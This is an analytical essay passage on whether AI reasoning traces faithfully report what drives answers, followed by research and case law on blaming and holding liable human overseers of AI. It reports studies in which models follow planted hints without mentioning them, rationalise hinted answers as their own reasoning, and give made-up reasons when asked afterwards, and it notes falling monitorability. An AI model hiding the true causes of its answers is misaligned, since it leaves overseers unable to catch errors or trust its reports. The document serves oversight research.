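hidden influence = share of hints followed × share of those not mentioned.

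The share of followed hints that a model mentions does not show how many of its answers have a hidden cause. A model that follows 2 hints in 100 and mentions neither scores 0 percent but has only 2 such answers, while one that follows 50 and mentions 40 scores 80 percent and has 10. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, measured how often eleven models followed hints and how often they mentioned the ones they followed, and found that neither rate predicted the other. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but mentioned them at an average rate, and GPT-5.5 left them out most often but followed only a moderate number.

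### Results since 2023

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, they added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted, but their explanations did not mention these features.

Developers later trained reasoning models, whose long traces leave more room to report an influence. Yanda Chen and colleagues ran the first large hint test on such models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. The unfaithful traces tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a long trace isn't necessarily a complete one.

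Young then tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the same six kinds of hint. Faithfulness scores ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted the scores better than size did. The scores vary too widely for any single figure to describe how faithful reasoning traces are.

How often models mentioned a hint also depended on the kind of hint. When it was the user's own opinion, models mentioned it in 53.9 percent of the cases where it had changed the answer. So if a doctor asks a chatbot about a scan and adds that she suspects pneumonia, the chatbot may repeat her opinion back to her but discuss only the scan in its trace. She could easily mistake this for independent confirmation.

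*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports a much lower figure from 9,154 trials on 11 leading models. Models given no special instructions mentioned the hint in 20.7 percent of trials. The rate was 2.0 percent for GPT-5.2, 32.3 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 48.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

But these percentages cover every question with a hint, including those on which the model ignored it. In one example, a tag marked "General Development Plan" as the meaning of GDP, and the model answered "Gross Domestic Product" without mentioning the tag. Mehta counts this as a failure to acknowledge the hint, although the hint did not change the answer. An overseer should worry instead about cases in which the model followed a wrong hint without mentioning it. Mehta's counts imply 382 of these, or 10 percent of the 3,819 trials in which the models were not told to report hints.

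Telling the models that researchers were monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. Telling them to look for hints and report them raised the reporting rate to 100 percent, but they also appeared to report hints in 68.2 percent of questions that had none. Both figures are doubtful because Mehta detected reports by searching for words such as "hint", so a model that wrote that a question contained no hints would presumably have been counted as reporting one. The instruction may also have made models more likely to follow wrong hints. In a separate comparison, models that received it followed 53.2 percent of the wrong hints, compared with 29.5 percent without it, though the two groups did not necessarily get the same questions.

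### The leading models of 2026

In 2025, Anthropic stated in several system cards (the safety reports it publishes with its models) that hint tests had become uninformative because its new models seldom used the hints. The Redwood replication contradicts this. All thirty models it tested, including Claude Fable 5 and several versions of GPT-5.6, still followed some wrong hints. The newer Claude models followed fewer than the models in the original study did, but more than the system cards suggested.

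Newer models are not consistently better at mentioning the hints they follow. GPT-5 mentioned them fairly often, but the GPT-5.6 models rarely did, even though they followed wrong hints more than most models. Open-weight models mentioned the hints they followed most often.

All thirty models were more faithful when the hint was wrong than when it was right, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. The gap fell to 19 points when the researchers dropped questions that a model sometimes got right without a hint. Young cites a similar result from Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to R1. The model acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. Perhaps a wrong hint conflicts with the model's own working, which gives the model something to comment on. This is mildly reassuring for overseers, because traces omit an influence less often when it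 leads to an error.

It is hard to tell whether the leading models report influences more often than in 2025. The replication could not reproduce the original results for R1, which followed far fewer wrong hints and scored much higher on faithfulness. With Claude 3 Opus as the judge, R1's faithfulness score came close to the published figure, so a change of judge may explain part of any apparent progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, lists no hint test in its contents.

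OpenAI measures a broader property it calls monitorability, which is roughly how much an observer can learn about a model's behaviour from its trace. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduces 13 evaluations for it. The model card for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI says in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that it is still investigating what its findings mean for more capable models. The decrease is consistent with GPT-5.6's low scores on the hint test, but the two measures differ too much to combine into one trend.

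### Asking the model afterwards

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested whether models asked to explain an answer would report a cause in their own reasoning traces. They asked three open-weight models for 50 kinds of list, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each kind had one item that the models almost always included, such as Einstein among the scientists.

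The team then inserted a sentence into the trace as if the model had written it. In an extreme version, the reason for rejecting Einstein was that he was human and the writer hated humans. In a plausible version, the reason was that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. Afterwards, the team asked the model why it had left him out.

| Model and inserted reason | Expected item still listed | Model gave the inserted reason when asked |
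|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, extreme | 26.4% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, plausible | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, extreme | 8.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-235B, plausible | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, extreme | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, plausible | 13.9% | 14.2% |

Without the inserted sentence, all three models listed the expected item more than 99 percent of the time. The text of a trace can therefore change the answer, which gives overseers some reason to read it. But when asked to explain their answers, the models usually gave another reason, such as wanting scientists from a variety of fields.

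The last column may be too low, especially for R1. The team reports follow-up answers for all 30,000 lists with an inserted sentence, apparently including those where the expected item still appeared and there was no omission to explain.

In this experiment, the inserted sentence was visible in the trace and missing only from the later explanation. An overseer who has the choice should therefore read the trace rather than ask for a justification, although readers in the experiment by Palod and colleagues found justifications more helpful. Using a keyword search, Young similarly found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 percent of traces but only 28.6 percent of the answer texts that followed.

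### Faithful and valid

A trace can report the true cause of an answer and still contain bad reasoning. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) propose assessing traces for both faithfulness and validity. A trace is valid if its steps support its conclusion.

Suppose a language model advises that a patient with chest pain can go home. His file contains normal test results and a note from the referring doctor that the pain is "probably indigestion".

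| | Valid reasoning | Invalid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The trace argues from the normal tests, and the tests decided the answer. | The trace argues that the doctor suspects indigestion, so it can't be the heart. The note decided the answer. |
| **Unfaithful** | The trace argues from the normal tests, but the note decided the answer. | The trace argues that the patient is only 50, so it can't be the heart. The note decided the answer. |

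An overseer can catch the invalid arguments by reading them. But she can't tell the two valid traces apart, although one leaves out what decided the answer. The omission doesn't harm this patient if the tests are enough to rule out a heart attack, just as a legal path through a maze is correct however the AI found it. The danger is greater when the evidence is mixed. If one blood test is slightly raised, the model might dismiss it as noise because of the doctor's note. Each step of the trace could be defensible, and she would not know that the model would have kept the patient in hospital without the note.

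Dhoot and colleagues found that traces like this became more common during OLMo 3's training. After an early stage, the model often worked out the right answer, then wrote that the hint disagreed and that it would follow the hint anyway. After a later stage that used preferences between pairs of answers, it followed fewer hints, but when it did follow one, it tended to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present it as its own reasoning. They studied only one model family this way, so other training methods may have different effects.

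Validity is easier to test than faithfulness if a program can check every step. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models on artificial arithmetic problems designed for such checks. In one problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (parts of the intestine). To count a manatee's organs, the model must add its glands to its ilea. A trace that instead adds the number of manatees to the ilea gets the right total, because each manatee also has 21 glands, but its reasoning is invalid.

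Even models trained only on valid traces made such errors. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any they had trained on, 31.6 percent of their correct answers came with invalid traces. More than half of these traces had no errors in form or arithmetic, so a reader who checked only the arithmetic would not have noticed that they were invalid.

The team also trained models on traces that belonged to other problems. These models never produced a valid trace, but they answered 82 percent of familiar problems correctly. An overseer therefore can't infer from a model's correct answers that its traces are sound. Still, these models were tiny compared with a modern chatbot, and the researchers deliberately trained them on the wrong traces. Puduppully and colleagues also stress that they did not measure faithfulness.

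The average of 82 percent also obscures a sharp decline in accuracy on longer problems. The models with mismatched traces solved nearly all problems of up to four steps but only 20 percent of those with fifteen, while models trained on valid traces solved 98.8 percent of the fifteen-step problems.

### When a model needs its trace

A model that can answer a question without writing anything down can put almost any argument in its trace. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes keep writing long after settling on an answer. On a harder problem, the model may need to write out intermediate results to use them later, so its trace is more likely to contain the steps that produced the answer. Emmons and colleagues made this argument in 2025 and supported it with tests on Google's Gemini models.

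Dhoot and colleagues repeated their test on eleven models from six families. Simple hints gave a wrong answer in a tag beside the question, while complex hints gave a rule from which the model had to calculate the wrong answer. They measured how often each model followed the hint without mentioning it, minus how often it chose the same wrong option without the hint. For simple hints, this difference ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points, with GPT-5.5 the highest. For complex hints, it was close to zero for most models and 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex hints but almost always mentioned them.

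The results support the argument, although models may have ignored complex hints even when they could have followed them without writing out their working. The researchers also tried other kinds of complex hint, including some that the models could work out without written reasoning. The models usually wrote out their working anyway, and no model followed more than 30 percent of any kind of hint without mentioning it. They seem to do this as much from habit as from need, and the researchers warn that further training could remove the habit.

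Many harmful influences on a model's answer need no calculation. A model can react to a doctor's guess, a patient's name or the order of the options without mentioning it. A model's need to write out its calculations therefore gives overseers the least protection against these influences.

Critics also argue that the hint test exaggerates the problem. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* reports that, for some models, more than half of the traces the hint test classed as unfaithful counted as faithful under other tests. When models had a larger budget for reasoning, they mentioned hints up to 90 percent of the time in some settings. A hint that a trace never mentioned could also affect the answer by changing what the trace contained. For instance, it might lead the model to discuss only the evidence for one option. A reader could then notice that the argument was one-sided, even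 if she couldn't tell why.

The hints are also artificial, since few real questions come with a leaked answer key. But Young cites Arcuschin and colleagues, who found frequent unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts, so planted hints are not the only cause. Young also cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that a trace can help detect bad behaviour even if it does not fully reflect what happened inside the model.

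### What careful reading cannot find

If a trace mentions a bad reason, the overseer has something to act on. If it mentions none, how reassured she should be depends on how often the model reports such reasons. Let *p* be the share of answers that some improper influence has changed and *m* the share of those whose traces mention it. If traces never report an influence that was absent, the chance that an answer with a clean trace was nevertheless influenced is

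p(1 − m) / (1 − pm).

Suppose an influence changes one answer in five. If it appears in 90 percent of the traces for those answers, a trace that omits it lowers the chance that it changed the answer from 20 percent to about 2 percent. If it appears in only 25 percent, as hints did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the chance falls only to about 16 percent.

If an explanation omits an influence on the model's answer, an overseer can't find it by reading more carefully. She might still catch a wrong answer by examining the patient or checking a source. But if nothing else reveals the influence, it would be unfair to blame her for missing it.

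Someone who suspects that a particular detail influenced the model's advice, such as the note about indigestion, can delete it and run the case again. If the advice changes, that is evidence that the note mattered, and the evidence is stronger if the change recurs over several runs. A hospital could do this for a sample of its cases, but a doctor with a few minutes per patient usually doesn't have time, and she would first have to suspect the note.

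Summaries make omissions more likely. For the overseer to learn of an influence, the trace has to mention it and the summary has to keep the mention:

chance that she sees it = chance that the trace mentions it × chance that the summary keeps it.

If the trace mentions an influence 60 percent of the time and the summary keeps 80 percent of those mentions, an overseer who reads only the summary will see it 48 percent of the time. The Redwood replication had only summaries for the newest Claude models and for all the GPT and Gemini models, so its scores for them don't distinguish hints the model left out of the trace from hints the summary dropped. Developers could tell the two apart by comparing the summaries with the full traces, but overseers who see only the summaries cannot.

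## Experiments on whom people blame

An overseer who misses an error because a trace left out its cause may still be blamed. To test whether having the trace adds to that blame, researchers can describe the same harm with and without an explanation.

### The same harm with and without an explanation

*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three experiments with 1,153 people. In the first, participants read that a technology company's AI system had rejected Taylor, an applicant for a job as a junior software developer. One group got no explanation, another read that Taylor lacked experience, and a third read that the system had rejected her because she was a woman. Participants then rated how much blame the AI, its developer and the company deserved. The explanation that Taylor lacked experience made no detectable difference to any of these ratings. The sexist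 explanation raised blame of the developer and the company, but not of the AI.

In the second experiment's scenario, Taylor went to an emergency room after three days of nausea and discomfort in her left arm. The hospital's AI classified her as non-critical, and after eight hours she either got medication from a doctor or died of a heart attack. People blamed the AI, the developer and the hospital more when she died. An ordinary explanation, that she had no pre-existing conditions, again had no significant effect of its own.

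The content of an explanation therefore mattered more than its presence, which gives developers a reason to keep embarrassing factors out of it.

These results count against the idea that any explanation automatically shifts blame. They also don't support Lima and colleagues' 2022 prediction that explanations would draw blame to the algorithm. They are less informative about overseers, because the "users" in these stories were the company and the hospital, and nobody checked the system's decisions before they took effect. The experiments therefore couldn't test whether an explanation makes an overseer look as if she should have known better. The first experiment was also designed to detect differences of half a standard deviation, so it could have missed a modest shift.

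In an older experiment, Kim and Hinds (2006) found that people blamed a machine's users less when the machine explained why it had made a mistake, which suggests that explanations can protect users. But users can't prevent a mistake with an explanation they get afterward, whereas an overseer gets the explanation before she decides.

### Blaming oneself for a poisonous mushroom

In *Moral reasoning in a digital age*, Leichtmann, Mara and colleagues (2024) put participants in a position closer to an overseer's. They asked 410 people to classify the mushrooms in 15 photographs as edible or not, with help from an AI app. About half saw only the app's classification. The others also saw which parts of the photograph had influenced the classification, along with similar examples. Everyone then imagined picking a mushroom on the app's advice and giving it to a friend, who fell ill.

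On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the AI's blame at 4.15 on average without explanations and 3.72 with them. They rated their own blame at 5.34 without explanations and 5.53 with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The lower blame of the AI somewhat supports the critics.

The finding did not hold up in a second experiment, in which the team tested three kinds of explanation separately with 501 people. None of them significantly changed how much people blamed the AI or themselves. The largest difference was among people who saw similar examples. They rated their own blame at 4.95, compared with 4.61 for people without explanations, but the difference was not significant once the team corrected for the three comparisons.

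The second experiment also bears on how explanations might shift blame. Participants who thought they could have recognised the wrong classification blamed themselves more, but the correlation was only 0.17, which accounts for about 3 percent of the variation in self-blame. Participants imagined the poisoning without seeing a photograph or a heat map, so they had to guess whether an explanation would have warned them. A real heat map centred on the wrong part of the mushroom might have a stronger effect.

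People who blamed the AI more did not blame themselves less. The correlation between the two kinds of blame was 0.01, so these participants, at least, didn't treat responsibility as a fixed amount to divide.

### How responsible users feel

How responsible a user feels may affect how carefully she checks the AI's answers. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The researchers set the AI to be wrong half the time. About half of the participants also saw which features of the car had influenced the AI's answer.

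The researchers conclude that explanations made the AI seem more transparent, that this moved people's sense of responsibility towards the AI, and that people who held the AI responsible were more likely to abandon a right answer for its wrong one. They estimated the strength of each link, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Multiplying the links gives the effect of explanations by this route:

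0.19 × 0.66 × 0.33 ≈ 0.04.

That is very small, and random assignment supports only the first link. People answered the questionnaire after judging the cars, so those who had given in to the AI may have called it transparent and responsible to justify themselves. The simple correlation between receiving explanations and holding the AI responsible was 0.10, which could be chance with 200 people.

If the effect is real, it is the opposite of what critics describe, since users with explanations feel less responsible. An overseer could end up worse off if she checks less because the AI seems to share the responsibility, while everyone else still holds her responsible for the result.

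### Overruling a correct alert

Experiments with mock jurors mostly deal with doctors. In the first experiment by Michael Bernstein's team, published in the journal NEJM AI in 2025, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient sued. Brown University gives these results:

| What the jurors read about the AI | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | about 56% |
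| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | about 73% |

The researchers call the extra blame in the last row an "AI penalty". It was about 17 percentage points compared with using no AI. The fall from 56 to 50 percent when the AI also missed the bleed could be due to chance, because with about 1,300 people in five groups the margin of error is at least 9 points.

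Some of this penalty may be fair, since an alert gives the radiologist a reason to look at the scan again. But jurors know that the alert was right, which the radiologist didn't know when she dismissed it. In the Moscow hospitals, 293 of about 1,350 flags (22 percent) were false alarms. Bernstein suspects that people think of AI as "magic" and assume it gets everything right. When jurors learned the AI's error rates, they had more sympathy for radiologists who had contradicted it.

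In this experiment, information about an AI's reliability reduced the blame on the overseer, but only the jurors received it. If the radiologist had also seen, for example, a score of 95 percent beside the flag, jurors might have thought she had even less excuse for dismissing the flag.

The AI penalty is blame for ignoring a correct alert. It is easy to confuse with the additional blame that critics claim would follow if the software had also shown her why it raised the alert, for example by outlining the bleed. Testing the critics' claim would mean telling every juror about the alert and only some of them about the outline. Only a rise above the 73 percent baseline would be a blame shift due to the explanation. None of the mock-juror experiments described here made that comparison.

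*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up by Bernstein's team, varied how the radiologist worked. Its 282 participants read about the same missed bleed, which the AI had correctly flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, she read it alone and then again with the AI's result, reaching the same wrong conclusion both times. Among participants told of a single reading, 106 of 142 (about 75 percent) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53 percent) among those told of two. The gap is about 22 points, with a margin of error of about 11, so the effect is probably substantial.

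In both versions, the patient suffered the same brain damage and the radiologist saw the same alert. The second reading made her look more careful, but it may not make radiologists better at finding bleeds. When Buçinca and colleagues made people choose, wait or click before seeing an AI's suggestion, the participants followed fewer wrong suggestions but also slightly fewer right ones. If radiologists react the same way, reading the scan alone first could make them a little more likely to overrule a correct alert, and less likely to be blamed for it. According to AJMC (2026), a journal on managed health care, nobody knows whether the second reading also reduces liability when the AI misses the abnormality.

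### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), about 2,000 American adults read about a physician choosing a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. The hospital's AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 milligrams every three weeks or an unusual dose of 4,500. The physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

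Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with new samples from the United States and Germany, mostly in 2023, and analysed the answers of 2,808 people. They included German physicians to represent court-appointed experts.

| The AI's advice and the physician's response | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
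| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a scale that ends at 7.)

When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants in all four samples thought rejecting it was less reasonable than accepting it. This is unsurprising, since a physician who rejected it went against both the AI and normal practice. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, participants in the newer samples rated accepting and rejecting it as about equally reasonable. These ratings give little support to lawyers' earlier worry that physicians who followed unorthodox advice from a computer would face more liability.

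German physicians were more lenient than either public, but they also rated rejecting standard advice about 0.7 points lower than accepting it. They judged accepting the unusual dose to be as reasonable as accepting the standard one, whereas both publics preferred the standard one. The physicians all worked at academic hospitals, and few may have had experience as court experts.

Tacconelli and colleagues present the American results as a successful replication, and the overall pattern is the same. But the penalty for rejecting standard advice was 1.90 points in 2020 and 0.71 in 2023. People may have become less impressed by AI, or the difference may come from changes in the sample and the wording of the question.

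People in these experiments seem to blame overseers more for overruling an AI that was right than for missing its errors. This is awkward for the critics, who worry about overseers being blamed for errors they could not have caught. The physician in the scenarios always chose wrongly, either accepting bad advice from the AI or rejecting good advice. The American public in 2020 rated physicians who accepted bad advice more favorably (5.4 on average) than those who rejected good advice (4.2). Bernstein's jurors also judged the radiologist less harshly when the AI had missed the bleed too.

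### An impossible standard for doctors

Shefali Patil, Christopher Myers and Yemeng Lu-Myers argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that AI puts doctors in an impossible position, because hospitals expect them to use it to reduce errors but leave them to work out when it is wrong. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025), doctors must avoid both relying on bad advice and ignoring good advice, and Myers calls the burden "almost superhuman". In Texas McCombs' *Guiding Doctors in the Age of AI*, Patil says a doctor who ignores the AI and makes a mistake will have to explain why, while a doctor who follows a mistaken AI is responsible because the AI isn't a person.

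Patil and her co-authors connect this to "superhumanization", the tendency to credit doctors with extraordinary mental and moral powers and hold them to unrealistic standards. They also cite research in which people saw physicians as more liable than hospitals, AI vendors or regulators when care involving AI went wrong. They think the problem is too little explanation, though, because vendors don't reveal how their systems work and doctors therefore can't judge when to trust the AI. They want hospitals to track where the AI succeeds and fails, share the results with doctors and let them practise in simulations.

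The juror experiments support this argument only in part. Half the jurors still sided against a radiologist who agreed with an AI that missed the bleed. But disagreeing with the AI is riskier, so a doctor who wants to avoid blame would do best to agree with it in doubtful cases, which defeats the purpose of having an overseer. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both radiology experiments, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists who disagree with the AI and turn out to be wrong know that "this will be used against you". They therefore have a reason to go along with it, and patients bear the cost of unnecessary scans and tests.

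How strong this incentive is depends on the chance of harm as well as the chance of blame. As Tobia and colleagues point out, a doctor's risk combines the two:

risk of liability = chance of harm × chance of being held liable if harm occurs.

Going by Bernstein's figures of 73 and 50 percent, people are about one and a half times as likely to hold a radiologist liable for a miss if she overruled the AI. If the same ratio applies to a doctor choosing a treatment, she should overrule the AI whenever its advice is more than one and a half times as likely to harm the patient as her own plan, even if she cares only about protecting herself. This extra liability should therefore change only fairly close decisions. But a doctor who remembers only that disagreement will count against her may defer much more often.

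### From a story to a verdict

Mock jurors read about a page and answer alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides and then argue with each other. Participants are also told to accept facts that lawyers would dispute. In the experiment by Tacconelli and colleagues, for example, they had to assume that the physician's decision had caused the harm. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, although lawyers consider what a jury would probably do when they negotiate settlements.

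The percentages also don't measure a patient's chance of winning a case, so the direction of an effect in these experiments is more trustworthy than its size. Suppose twelve jurors, drawn at random from people like those in Bernstein's follow-up, go with their initial majority. If each has a 75 percent chance of siding with the patient, at least seven will do so about 94 percent of the time. If each has a 53 percent chance, at least seven will do so about 47 percent of the time. On this crude model, a gap of 22 points between individuals becomes a gap of 47 points between juries. The true figures could be quite different, because courts often require more than a bare majority and discussion changes minds.

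Another difficulty is that the experiments often let people blame the AI, which a court cannot do. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (November 2026) gave 199 mock jurors cases of harm, such as a fake kidnapping call or a loss of data, and asked them to divide the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI itself. Thirty-six percent of the jurors assigned some fault to the AI. To see where that blame would go, the researchers then told the jurors that an AI can't legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

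In 27 to 73 percent of the cases in which a juror had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim instead of the company behind the AI. The users in these stories were not professional overseers, and the experiment did not vary explanations. Still, it shows that a fall in blame of the AI, like the one in the first mushroom experiment, is hard to translate into law, because some of the blame people place on an AI would otherwise fall on its user.

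The medical experiments have the opposite gap. Tobia's and Tacconelli's teams asked only about the physician, and the main question in both of Bernstein's experiments was whether the radiologist was liable, so their results can't show whether blaming the clinician more led people to blame the hospital or the vendor less. That is the other half of the critics' claim.

### Errors and blame in the same experiment

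To find out whether explanations expose overseers to blame without helping them, researchers would have to measure both effects. Matschak and colleagues came closest, because they recorded how often participants gave in to wrong advice and how responsible participants held the AI. But nobody in their experiment came to harm, and no outsider judged the participants. Leichtmann and colleagues also had data on decisions and blame from the same people, but they published the two sets of results separately and asked about blame for an imagined mistake rather than one the participant had made.

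A better experiment could build on the one by Jabbour and colleagues, in which a biased model's explanations highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Researchers could tell mock jurors about a clinician who accepted one of the model's wrong diagnoses, show half of them the explanation that highlighted bone, and ask all of them how much they blamed the clinician, the hospital and the vendor. If the jurors who saw the explanation blamed the clinician much more, they would be blaming her for failing to use a clue that had given real clinicians little or no help.

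## Liability law and the informed user

Several of the rules courts use to decide who pays for harm depend on what the user of a product knew or should have known. A court may treat someone as an informed user if she knows the product's risks from the maker or from her training. This can make her liable where an uninformed user would not be, and it can end the maker's duty to warn her.

### What a careful professional would have done

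To win a case against a clinician, a patient usually has to prove negligence, meaning that the clinician took less care than a reasonable member of the profession would have and that this caused the harm. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, explains how English courts apply this test. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy after his doctors gave him no relaxant drugs. The court did not find them negligent, because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted what they did. *Bolitho* (1997) clarified that the accepted practice must also have a logical basis, so a practice can be negligent even if a body of professionals accepts it.

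Special knowledge can raise this standard, but inexperience or not knowing what colleagues know doesn't lower it. If a radiologist knows that her software often misses bleeds near the base of the skull, a court will expect her to act on that, even if most radiologists have never heard of the problem.

The American judge Learned Hand put the idea of reasonable care into a formula in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

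B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the chance of harm without it and L the size of the harm. English courts weigh similar factors without the formula. It resembles the rule for when checking a maze is worthwhile, except that L now includes the patient's loss as well as the overseer's.

A flag raises P considerably. In the Moscow study, about 78 percent of the flagged scans showed bleeding, compared with about 2 percent of the rest. A second look at an outlined spot might take half a minute, so a radiologist who dismissed a flag without taking that look would struggle to defend herself. On an unflagged scan, the risk of bleeding is small, but the bleeding could be anywhere in the image, so the only precaution is to read the whole scan again.

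The law professor David Simon told Medical Economics (2025) that AI will probably change the standard of care, which defines what counts as reasonable, but gradually and in certain subspecialties first.

### Expecting more of people who can see the reasons

Andrew Selbst argued in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) that AI could stop negligence law from working as intended. Negligence depends on foreseeable harm, but users can't foresee the errors of a system that relies on patterns no human would think of. People also have limited capacity to monitor a machine. If courts accept these excuses, injured people may get nothing from the user, but if courts reject them, users must meet a standard they can't reach. Selbst thought oversight not based on individual fault would probably work better.

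Berz's account of English law leaves less room for the first excuse. Courts ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether anyone could have predicted exactly how it would happen. Every radiologist knows that diagnostic software sometimes misses things. Like a standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes, that knowledge may satisfy a court that a miss was foreseeable without helping the radiologist find the scan on which it happened.

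In *Explainable AI under Contract and Tort Law* (2020), Philipp Hacker and colleagues predicted that doctors and managers might soon have to use explainable models to avoid liability. On this view, a doctor who can see why a model gave its answer is better able to notice errors, so a court can hold her more responsible for catching them.

Berz develops the idea for medicine. A clinician has no duty to follow an AI system merely because it is more accurate on average. She may have such a duty only when the system is lawfully on the market, a body such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence has endorsed it, it suits the patient, and she can understand in clinical terms why it gave its recommendation. If she rejects the recommendation when all these conditions are met, she should be ready to justify her decision.

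Explanations can also create a duty to doubt. Berz thinks a clinician may be liable if a heat map highlights a region that doesn't fit the diagnosis and she fails to test the output by other means. The lack of an explanation may also oblige her to investigate further when a patient's life is at stake. If an examination or laboratory test then confirms the output, she can reasonably rely on it.

The weak point is what counts as an explanation the user can understand. Berz names heat maps and lists of weighted factors as tools that could qualify, so a court might accept a heat map like those that barely helped the clinicians tested by Jabbour and colleagues. Berz acknowledges that explanations and confidence scores can overwhelm people, and recommends showing the patient's most influential features, the model's uncertainty, and whether the patient differs from those in the training data. This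 sounds more useful than a heat map, though somebody would still have to test it on clinicians.

### When nobody can explain the output

A patient who can't find out why a system failed may be unable to prove that anyone was negligent. Berz argues that opacity should not help a defendant who controlled the missing information. English courts already reason this way in other disputes. In *Keefe* (2010), an employer had failed to carry out mandatory noise measurements, so the court viewed the worker's evidence more favourably and the employer's with scepticism. In *Shawe-Lincoln* (2012), the court refused to reason this way about a missing call log, because nobody had a duty to keep it.

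The principle protects patients, and may also protect the clinician, when it is applied to a vendor that deleted its system's records. But Berz also applies it to clinicians and hospitals, and writes that a party using a black box "may not be permitted to hide inside it". A clinician would need to record what the system recommended and how she weighed it against the other evidence. A radiologist can record that she looked at an outlined spot and judged it to be a calcification, but not why the software outlined it if the vendor never told her. Whether this rule is fair to her therefore depends on how strictly courts apply the condition about control.

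Record-keeping also takes time that she could spend on scans. A note of her reasons may help the patient's lawyer as easily as it helps her, because it shows what she saw and dismissed.

### Warning someone who should know better

Patients can also sue the maker of a product. In the United States, they often claim that the maker failed to warn of a danger or that the design was unsafe. Information given to a professional affects these two claims very differently.

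Under the learned intermediary rule, makers of prescription drugs and medical devices can usually meet their duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor instead of the patient, since the doctor can weigh the risks for each person. This holds even if the doctor never passes the warning on. How far the rule extends to diagnostic software is unsettled.

The rule has an exception. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes influential summaries of the law called Restatements. Its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) requires a maker to warn the patient when it has reason to know that clinicians won't be in a position to reduce the risk. Telling a radiologist that software misses one bleed in 25 does not put her in a position to find that bleed. Warning the patient wouldn't help find it either, so a different design may be the better remedy.

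A related rule covers sophisticated users, whose training should already have taught them about a danger. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), a trained air-conditioning technician blamed his lung disease on a gas that refrigerant gives off when heated. The California Supreme Court held that the maker had no duty to warn him if technicians like him should have known of the danger, whether or not he personally did. If courts treated clinicians as sophisticated users of AI, a maker could escape a failure-to-warn claim by showing that competent clinicians should know how such systems fail. General training in AI might support that defence even if it didn't help clinicians recognise a particular error.

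The rules on design are less favourable to makers. The institute's 1965 Restatement let sellers assume that users would read and follow a warning, so a product that was safe if they did was not defective. The 1998 version rejects this. If a maker can reasonably remove a risk by changing the design, it can't leave a significant part of that risk in place and rely on a warning instead, because people may miss the warning, stop paying attention or lack the motivation to follow it. The research on standing AI disclaimers supports that reasoning.

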